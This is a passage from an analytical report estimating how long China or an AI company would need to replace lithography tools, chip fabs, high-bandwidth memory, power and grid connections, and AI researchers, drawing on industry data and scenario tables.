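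These obstacles seem more serious for EUV than for DUV. SMIC has years of practice with ASML's immersion machines, so it can compare a domestic machine with them on the same production line. No Chinese chipmaker has run an EUV machine. On present evidence, 7 nm DUV looks most likely early in the 2032 to 2038 range, while the estimate for EUV is still the late 2030s or later. AI is the main reason to allow for an earlier date.

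### Signs to watch

The best evidence will come from chip factories. The AI Futures Project advises readers to pay little attention to announcements about single machines and to watch whether chipmakers put domestic machines to work on real wafers. The following signs would justify changing the forecast:

- SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory maker CXMT orders more Aishengna machines after using the first ones. A second order would show more than the first, which the government may have arranged.
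- A chipmaker uses the machines for the most demanding layers of a chip. SMEE's tools found buyers mostly in packaging, the least demanding use.
- A domestic machine makes 7 nm chips in volume before 2030. That would put China several years ahead of ASML's pace. If the machines of 2026 are still in testing in 2029, the later half of the range becomes more likely.
- The Shenzhen prototype prints working chips. By 2028 this would meet Beijing's goal, but ASML's history suggests that commercial use could still be a decade away.
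- A Chinese EUV source runs at 250 watts for months. ASML had that power in 2018, a year before its customers began commercial production.
- Chinese firms supply their own EUV mirrors and photoresist. News about these parts would matter more than another light source, since optics appear to be furthest behind.

Some earlier hints will come from policy. Chinese academics and chip executives have proposed that the five-year plan to 2030 target stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line built entirely from domestic equipment. A trial line by 2030 would be consistent with commercial 7 nm production in the early 2030s.

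Once a rival can build a working EUV machine, the number it builds will matter as much as their quality. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, and aims for more than 80 in 2027. If China builds its first ten commercial EUV machines in 2038, it will have only a small fraction of the capacity available to its rivals, even though it has mastered the technology.

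## Estimating the time to replace chip factories and memory

A lithography machine is one of hundreds of tools in a chip factory, or fab. Building a fab and getting it producing takes about two to four years if a company can buy all the tools. A company that cannot buy EUV machines must wait until someone builds them, which for China probably means the late 2030s or later. The common estimate of a decade for a fab combines these two cases and is inaccurate for both.

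### When every tool is for sale

TSMC has built fabs for the same family of chips, 5 nm and its 4 nm refinement, in both Taiwan and the United States.

| Stage | Tainan, Taiwan | Phoenix, Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | January 2018 | April 2021 |
| First tools arrive | Early 2019 | December 2022 |
| Volume production starts | Second quarter of 2020 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Construction to production | About 28 months | About 43 months |

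TSMC announced the Arizona plant in May 2020, and permits and site preparation took most of a year before construction started. The building was ready for tools after another 20 months. Workers then had to connect each machine to power, gases, chemicals and very pure water. Next, engineers had to qualify the process by running test wafers until the chips passed reliability tests, and then slowly raise the yield. These last stages took two years. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the tools. It sent technicians from Taiwan and started production slightly ahead of the new date.

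TSMC says the yield at its Arizona factory is comparable to Taiwan's. But its engineers were copying a process that the company had run in Tainan for more than four years, and a newcomer would have to develop its own process.

Building times differ less between countries than the Arizona delay suggests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 654 days from construction to production in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. The American average rose to 918 days by the 2010s. China therefore builds fabs about as fast as its competitors, but it lacks the equipment to put in them.

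If a supplier stopped selling finished chips while toolmakers kept selling tools, an experienced chipmaker could replace the supply in roughly three to five years, including the time to get permits.

### How SMIC manages without EUV

An immersion DUV machine can print lines about 76 nm apart, center to center, in one exposure. Tom's Hardware reports that the closest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nm apart. SMIC achieves this spacing with self-aligned quadruple patterning. The factory prints widely spaced lines and coats them with a thin film. It then etches away everything except the film on the two sides of each line, so that every printed line leaves two thinner ones. Repeating these steps turns the two lines into four. Further exposures then cut these regular stripes into circuits.

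SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for several layers. But SemiAnalysis took apart chips made with both processes and found that SMIC's is behind on cost and maturity because it needs more patterning steps. The extra steps also occupy scarce machines, and the denser layout limits designers' options. The phone processor that SemiAnalysis examined does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021.

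SMIC's N+3 process is described as either 7 nm or 5 nm, so a headline about "Chinese 5 nm" may refer to chips that SMIC already makes. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* puts N+3 well short of the commercial 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. The next version, N+4, should be about 20 percent denser. The research group Epoch AI expects N+4 to be used in an AI chip that Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips, plans to release in late 2028. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can go beyond a 5 nm equivalent this decade, and expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense over that period.

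Yield matters more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of working dies (the individual pieces of silicon) is

$Y = e^{-AD}$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC does not publish its yield, so Epoch AI uses an illustration. If 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density.

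This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC made many of them. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the defect density in Epoch AI's illustration, 18 percent of the larger dies and 35 percent of the smaller ones would work. A standard wafer would then provide enough working dies for about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Each 950 does about two-thirds as much computing as a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much in total.

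At 25 chips per wafer, making a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. If defects were twice as common, it would take more than 9,000. For comparison, TSMC's capacity for 2 nm chips alone is set to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

SMIC has little capacity to spare. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that it ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure is company-wide and includes many older production lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that a shortage of 7nm wafers holds back Chinese AI chips more than a lack of design skill does. SMIC also cannot freely expand its most advanced lines, because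 it needs Dutch permission to import more immersion machines until Chinese ones are good enough.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to join it to the processor. The number of finished chips depends on whichever of the three is scarcest:

$N = y \cdot \min\left(\frac{L}{l}, \frac{M}{m}, P\right)$

Here $L$ is the number of working processor dies and $l$ is the number each chip needs. $M$ and $m$ are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks. $P$ is the number of chips the packaging lines can handle, and $y$ is the share that survives packaging. When memory is the scarcest part, making more processor dies does not increase the number of finished chips.

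In 2026 memory is the scarcest part for Huawei. China's main producer, CXMT, was putting only about 5,000 wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis projects 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. A second producer, XMC, is much smaller. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best.

Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of HBM. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. This chip works best for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei saves HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that CXMT announced mass production of a new generation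 of ordinary memory in September 2026. That should help with chips like the 950PR, but it is not evidence that CXMT can make more HBM.

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, so the stockpile would have lasted it about two years. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make roughly as much computing capacity in 2028 as it does in 2026 with foreign help. Huawei would therefore need about four years from the cut-off to replace its current volume, and would face a shortage for about two of them. It could reduce the shortage by making more chips with the slower memory.

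Packaging looks like the easiest link to replace. The market for the most advanced kind is highly concentrated, but Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged ordinary chips for decades. The export controls also leave out many of the tools for joining dies directly, copper to copper. Besi, a Dutch maker of such tools, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

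Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging. It wants to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 of 2028, and a 20 percent denser process can supply only a small part of that. The rest must come from larger dies or more dies per package, so each failed package wastes more silicon and memory. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack processor dies vertically in its AI chips as well. Both dies in a stack must work, so in Epoch AI's example about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures.

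### Chinese output compared with Nvidia's

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI processors, began shipping the H100 in 2022. Analysts usually measure chips in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with the H100's. This measure leaves out memory and software.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes this as a roughly 25-fold gap. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and each will be much less powerful. Its Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which puts it roughly four years behind Nvidia.

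Even this output depends on foreign parts. About 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips use stockpiled memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other memory, Nvidia would lead it by a factor of nearly 200 in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That implies Huawei is starting from less than 0.5 percent of Nvidia's production, which fits Epoch AI's estimate only if chips with foreign memory or slower Chinese memory are excluded.

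The 200-fold gap is the product of two smaller gaps. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in computing per gigabyte to rise to nine times, which would leave a total gap of about 100 times. Even if Chinese memory makers met all their plans, the total gap would only halve, because weaker processors would by then contribute nearly as much to it as the shortage of memory. If Huawei put more processor silicon with each stack of memory, it would need more wafers from SMIC, whose capacity could then become the limit.

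How long replacement takes therefore depends mostly on the volume that counts as enough.

| Yearly volume that counts as enough | When Huawei could reach it |
|---|---|
| Its own 2026 output, using only Chinese HBM | About 2028 |
| Half of Nvidia's 2026 output | About 2030, in an optimistic scenario |
| Nvidia's output in the same year | Not by 2030 |

In the optimistic scenario, Chinese firms start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some estimates, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei might then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at least half of what Nvidia makes in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

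Huawei also seems unable to make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has therefore shelved plans to sell them worldwide. Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. This is weak evidence that output will rise sooner, because an earlier date does not by itself provide more memory or wafers.

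The difficulty of replacing Western chips also depends on whether they are used to train models or to run them. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In an earlier report on Huawei's production, SemiAnalysis found that Western chips still handled most of DeepSeek's user traffic. In December 2026, however, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model is easier because it does not require tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks. It also often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar if it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

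Chinese chips may become usable for training soon after they are usable for running models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. A reasonable estimate is that replacing the chips used for frontier training would take several years longer than replacing those used to run models.

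Satellite images show the effect of scarce chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, then worked out which chips would fill it. They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

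Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, and only two others that Cottier and Bye reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. It would have been about the largest in the world in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months, but its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow only to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The supply of chips seems to limit the site more than land or power does. Its buildings take about two years from shell to operation, and the region has plenty of electricity, but by August 2026 the site had probably taken 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March.

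### Smuggling, renting and stocks

A country can also get computing capacity without making its own chips. An estimated 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, the middle of a range that Camba puts at 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Camba describes distributors in Singapore and Malaysia using shell companies and false documents.

The cases made public since then are much smaller than the total must be. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

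Illicitly obtained parts may have mattered more than smuggled finished chips. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei got about 3 million dies this way, enough for the equivalent of a million H100s. That is seven times the central estimate for chips smuggled that year, assuming each was worth about one H100, and more than Huawei's entire output in 2026. But TSMC is unlikely to be deceived this way again, so the purchase was closer to a one-time stock than a continuing supply.

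Smuggled memory is harder to measure. Epoch AI infers the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors and calls the result highly speculative. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese producers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Renting is probably the largest of these routes, and it is legal. A Chinese company can pay a foreign cloud provider to run its work on chips that never enter China. American rules don't limit how much a customer may rent, even of chips that Nvidia may not ship to China, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Providers don't publish how much China rents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a *South China Morning Post* story, gives an estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents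 for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, China rents more capacity abroad in 2026 than Huawei makes that year.

Renting also leaves the rival exposed to the same controller. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes smuggling and foreign rental as partial solutions that new American rules could cut off. A provider can end a rental contract in a day, while a smuggled chip keeps working until it breaks.

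In an example that combines these routes, a country starts with no AI chips and needs 4 million H100-equivalents in use by the end of the first year and 8 million by the end of the second. Its first-year supply resembles China's in 2026, counting each smuggled chip as one H100. In the second year, domestic production doubles, the stock of foreign memory has run out, smuggling continues at the same rate, and rental grows as forecast.

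| Source (million H100-equivalents in use) | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made with domestic memory | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Chips made with stockpiled memory | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Chips made with smuggled memory | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| Total | 2.02 | 5.00 |
| Need | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Shortage | 1.98 | 3.00 |

The country meets half of its need in the first year and about 63 percent in the second, but the shortage grows from 2 million to 3 million because the need also grows. Without the other routes, home production would have met only 13 percent of the need in the first year. Doubling the smuggling of finished chips in both years would reduce the second-year shortage by less than a tenth.

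Rental has a much larger effect. If foreign governments ended rentals during the second year, the country would have 2.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 5 million and would meet only 28 percent of its need. Counting only factories would leave out most of the computing power the country could use, but rented capacity can't be considered replaced, because the country could lose it quickly.

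## Estimating the time to replace power plants and grid connections

A country's electricity supply depends mostly on what it builds at home, so when an AI company cannot get enough power, the cause is usually a utility, a regulator or an equipment maker with a backlog of orders. Rhodium Group considers power and transmission the main limit on new data centres everywhere outside China.

Foreign governments do have some control over equipment. Only three companies make the gas turbines that AI's largest new power plants need, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). They are GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan. If all three governments banned exports, they could delay gas plants in countries such as Qatar and Brazil, where GE Vernova signed new contracts in the second quarter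 of 2026. China would suffer less because it relies mainly on coal and increasingly on solar and wind. China could also retaliate by restricting transformer exports, since Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* lists it among the countries where buyers now look for spare factory capacity.

Domestic companies are often the most exposed. A start-up that wants a gigawatt in Virginia competes for power lines and turbines with much richer companies that may have reserved theirs years ago, and it counts as cut off from the day the utility refuses its request.

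### From a request to a running data centre

The company first asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load and what it would cost to reinforce them. The company then signs an agreement and pays a deposit. The utility orders transformers and builds a substation and perhaps a new line. If the region has too little generation, someone must also build a power plant and apply separately to connect it.

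Data centres and power plants therefore wait in separate queues. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the utility Dominion Energy used to connect large customers in three to four years. Axios (2024) reported that Dominion said in 2024 the wait could reach seven years. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor now puts the average wait there for a 100-megawatt connection at seven years. The area still added more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity in 2025, presumably for customers who had applied years earlier.

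Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that grid operators study each proposed power plant to find out what new equipment the grid would need and who should pay for it. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's newest figures, published in July 2026, the median time from a plant's application to a signed connection agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time to operation was more than five. The five years include construction, so adding the time to build the plant would count it twice.

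These medians also leave out the projects that developers abandoned. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75 percent. More than 40 percent withdrew after signing an agreement. An estimate for a data centre that depends on one particular plant therefore needs to allow for the chance that nobody ever builds the plant.

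The wait for a grid connection is longest where demand is greatest. At PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., plants took less than two years on average to go from application to operation in 2008 and more than eight in 2025, according to an analysis by the research group RMI that Quartz (2026) reported. But the national queue has begun to shrink. It peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counted 1,919 gigawatts in June 2026. Most of the decline came from withdrawals, which leave engineers with fewer speculative projects to study but add no power.

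Planning and building a long transmission line can take longer than the wait in any connection queue. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, began planning it in 2006 and did not start construction until 2023. They expected construction to take less than three years.

New nuclear plants are slow to build even after regulators approve them. Construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to seven years.

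Estimates of the wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between transmission lines and a site, range from one year to four. Analysts at the consultancy PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives two to three years, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives more than one year for most units and more than two for the largest. Patrick Tarver, a broker, gave the lowest estimate, telling Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months.

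Tarver measures the wait only from when the buyer approves the engineering drawings, and he has a commercial interest because he sells transformers. Still, he argues that utilities buy only from manufacturers on their approved lists and never hear from the others, which plausibly explains part of the delay. If he is right, a utility could shorten its wait by approving more suppliers, although it would have to test their products first. New factories should help too. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building a plant in Virginia that should become the country's largest by 2028.

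### Waiting in line and building

A customer who orders a gas turbine spends most of the wait while the factory makes turbines for other people. The time until it runs is roughly

$t \approx \frac{Q}{\mu} + b$

where $Q$ is the capacity that earlier customers have ordered, $\mu$ is the factory's yearly output, and $b$ is the time to make and install the customer's own turbine.

GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract in July 2026 and was producing 20 gigawatts a year, according to its *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026). At that rate, it would need almost six years to deliver them all. But it plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily to those levels, it will ship about 113 gigawatts by the end of 2030, consistent with its statement that it will be mostly sold out through that year. A customer who signs in December 2026 should therefore expect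 a turbine in 2031, followed by a year or two of installation.

Siemens Energy may be able to deliver sooner. S&P Global reported that in the spring of 2026 the company had no free slots until its 2028 financial year, and that its 2029 and 2030 slots were filling quickly. By August, Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi had one of 35, according to Jaffe (2026). GE Vernova's total of 116 gigawatts is much larger partly because it includes 63 gigawatts of reservations that are not yet orders.

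One buyer can get turbines sooner without any increase in production. Data centres account for only about 20 percent of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract, and utilities and other traditional customers account for the rest. An AI company could try to buy another customer's place in the queue, or a government could order the factory to serve data centres first. Either would save the company years, but the country would have no more turbines than before. A company's replacement time can therefore be much shorter than a country's, even when both need the same machine.

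A regulator can speed up connection studies for everyone, which it cannot do for turbines. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to change how they connect large customers. A general rule would have taken two to five years to write, according to the American Action Forum, so FERC sent each operator its own order with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. The operators had to respond by 17 August, and the orders do not cover utilities outside their regions, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

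Another law firm, White & Case, describes two changes that could save time. Grid operators must create faster studies for power plants next to the data centres they serve. They must also offer temporary "non-firm" service, which lets a data centre draw power before the utility finishes reinforcing the grid, provided the operator can interrupt it. FERC had already ordered similar options for PJM in December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. These orders can remove much of the time spent on studies, but the data centre still needs transformers.

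### Faster routes

The quickest way around the queue is to generate power on site. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, filled an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia processors in 122 days. The local utility could supply only about 8 megawatts at first and 50 later that summer, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Its full 150-megawatt grid connection was ready in May 2025, about a year after work began. By then the data centre had been running for at least eight months.

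By that spring an environmental group had counted 35 turbines at the site, totaling about 420 megawatts. Local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for only 15 turbines. xAI therefore saved time on permitting as well as on the grid connection, and a company in a stricter county might not be able to do the same.

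Many on-site plants use aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines and typically produce 30 to 50 megawatts each. A one-gigawatt site would need 20 to 33 of them, plus spares. GE Vernova shipped 16 in the second quarter of 2026, so one such site would use four to six months of its shipments. On-site power is quick for the first companies that choose it, but the queue is already growing, since GE Vernova took orders for 61 turbines in the same quarter.

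Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, are even faster to install. Bloom Energy, the leading maker, has promised 50 megawatts within 90 days of an order. It planned to have the capacity to make two gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need half a year of its entire production.

Batteries can supply a site with stored power during the few hours when the grid has none to spare, and a data centre can also reduce its demand at those times. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American power systems could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent during such hours. That cut equals about 22 hours at full power, whereas a data centre that waits another year for a connection loses 8,760 hours. However, the estimate covers generation, and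 a particular site may still lack a line with enough capacity.

CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* finds that many regional grids still model data centres as if they were steel mills that can never reduce their load, and overlook the generators and batteries that many data centres have. Some of the grid reinforcement that data centres wait for may therefore be unnecessary.

Reopening an old plant avoids most of the construction but can still take years. When Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy power from a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the owner planned to restart it in 2028. Very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

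A company can often save more time by choosing another location. A data centre used for training does not need to be near the model's users, so a developer facing a seven-year wait in Virginia can look for a region with spare generation and transmission capacity. Other developers are doing the same, and connection requests from large users in Texas reached about 410 gigawatts in April 2026. Most of that cannot be real demand, but grid engineers still have to work out which requests are serious.

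### The United States and China

China's National Energy Administration reported about 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, roughly 540 gigawatts, or 16 percent, more than a year earlier. American developers added about 53 gigawatts in 2025, so China added as much every five weeks as the United States did all year.

This comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because about four-fifths of its new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power for only a fraction of the year. But most American additions were also solar, wind and batteries. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, lists only 6.3 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2026. American connection queues hold 253 gigawatts of proposed gas capacity, which would take about 40 years to build at that pace. Gas projects move through the queue faster than others, according to Carbon Direct's *AI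 Meets the Grid* (2026), so turbine supply probably limits them more than grid connections do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* also notes that China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, while its data centres used an estimated 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 in the United States. Data centres therefore use about three times as large a share of electricity in the United States as in China. A new gigawatt is a proportionally smaller addition to China's grid, and Chinese planners can decide to build power lines before there are customers for them.

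Because of these differences, the two countries would need very different amounts of time to replace the same gigawatt. China has already done much of the work, so its remaining wait may be no longer than the two years it takes to finish a data centre building. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, for example, has plenty of electricity but too few chips. An American company has often ordered its chips but doesn't know when it will get power. Each country could change its own position through domestic decisions, though the United States would need more time.

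### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose an American company decides on 1 January 2027 to build a one-gigawatt data centre. It can connect to the grid in a crowded region, where the utility needs a new gas plant to serve it, or generate its own power on site with small turbines and engines. The times in this example are assumptions based on the waits above, and work on the different links happens in parallel.

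| Link | Grid connection | On-site power |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and agreement, then a new line and substation | 2 + 4 = 6 years | Not needed |
| Large turbines, then installation at the utility's plant | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 years | Not needed |
| Large transformers | 2.5 years | Not needed |
| Small turbines and engines, installed | Not needed | 2.5 years |
| Air permit and gas pipeline | Not needed | 2 years |
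| Switchgear and smaller transformers | 1 year | 1 year |
| Data centre building | 2 years | 2 years |
| Slowest link | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| Total with six months of testing | 6.5 years | 3 years |

The grid route would deliver full power in mid-2033, with the line and substation taking the longest, including the studies that come first. The on-site route would deliver full power at the start of 2030, with the small generators taking the longest. If the company already had those generators on order, the permit, pipeline and building would take the longest, and the total would fall to two and a half years.

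The on-site route loses its advantage if the company insists on large turbines to save fuel. It would then wait as long for them as the utility does, and the site would take six years. A company in a hurry would probably start with small generators and replace them later. It could also open part of the site as soon as the first units arrived, as xAI did.

If a new FERC rule cut the studies from two years to six months, the company would get its power only six months earlier. The line and substation would be ready after four and a half years, but the gas plant would still take five and a half. Interruptible service would save much more time if the existing grid had room outside peak hours. The company could then do without the new line and the new plant at first, and the large transformers would take the longest. It could start after three years, as fast as by generating its own power.

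### Physical limits and permission

A reasonable estimate is that an American company would need three to seven years to get a gigawatt of power, and possibly longer. It can sometimes have the first hundred megawatts on site within months. Judging by past American projects, a new reactor or a long transmission line is likely to take a decade or more.

The example also gives a rough idea of how much of the delay is physical work. Suppose the government put the grid project first in every queue. Studies might then take six months, and the line and substation two years. The factory could make the turbines in about a year, and workers could install them in another year and a half. The transformers would take about a year. The grid connection and the turbines would each take two and a half years, and the whole project would take three years instead of six and a half. More than half of the original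 time would therefore have been spent waiting for permission or behind other customers.

A government could do this for a few sites, but it would soon run into the limits of its factories. If it wanted 50 gigawatts of GE Vernova turbines for AI by the end of 2030, it would have to add 27 gigawatts to the roughly 23 that data centres already have under contract. Those 27 would come from utilities and foreign buyers, and are nearly a third of what they have on order. Taking them would be a political decision that did serious harm to everyone else who needs electricity. To supply the data centres without taking turbines from other customers, GE Vernova would have to expand faster than it plans to, and it already expects to need until 2030 to raise its output by half.

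## Estimating the time to replace AI researchers

A laboratory that loses one researcher can often hire another within weeks. A team that has trained a frontier model takes longer to replace, and a national supply of graduates takes longer still. It is unclear which of these the common estimate of "years" refers to.

Replacement time also depends on the job. Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes research scientists, who come up with new methods, from research engineers, who build the software to test them, and from data centre engineers, who keep thousands of chips working together. The group proposes programmes that would train entry-level data centre technicians within a year, but research scientists take much longer to train.

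### Training a person

People who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024 had spent a median of 5.7 years in the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The median time since their bachelor's degree was eight years, including any master's degrees and jobs in between. If a new graduate then needs two or three years at a laboratory that trains large models, training a researcher takes about eight or nine years from the start of the doctorate, or 14 to 15 from the end of school. An employer could save time by hiring people without doctorates and training them on the job, which might take three or four years.

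A country with working universities does not have to wait that long for its first replacements, because it has students at every stage. If it loses $L$ researchers and its universities produce $g$ suitable graduates a year, the replacement time is roughly

$t \approx \frac{L}{g} + e$

where $e$ is the time a graduate needs to gain experience. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which covers researchers who published at three leading machine learning conferences, counts 596 who earned doctorates in China in 2025. If China lost 1,200 such people, two graduating classes would restore the number, and another two or three years of work would restore much of the experience. The total is four or five years. China would still have fewer researchers than it would have had without the loss, since those graduates would otherwise have added to the workforce.

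Building such a supply from very little takes a decade or more. The same site counts 164 Chinese-affiliated researchers who finished doctorates in 2015, in China or abroad, and 1,480 who finished in 2025. This overstates the growth, because the count includes only people who published between 2020 and 2025, and some of the 2015 graduates had stopped publishing before 2020. But China has clearly done most of the work of building its supply already.

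American universities are still producing more graduates each year, though probably not for much longer. The 63 departments that report every year to the Computing Research Association awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16 percent more than the year before, but their new enrolments fell by 15 percent. A doctorate takes nearly six years, so employers will see fewer new graduates around 2031.

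### Hiring from other laboratories

Companies that need experienced researchers usually hire them from other companies rather than wait for universities to train them. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In June 2026, Google lost two senior researchers in the same week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led the protein-structure project AlphaFold, went to Anthropic (Southern (2026), *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

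The company that pays most can replace a researcher in months by hiring one from another company. As with a place in the queue for gas turbines, one company's gain is another's loss, so the total number of researchers doesn't grow. A country can gain researchers this way only if they are willing to move there.

### Where researchers study and work

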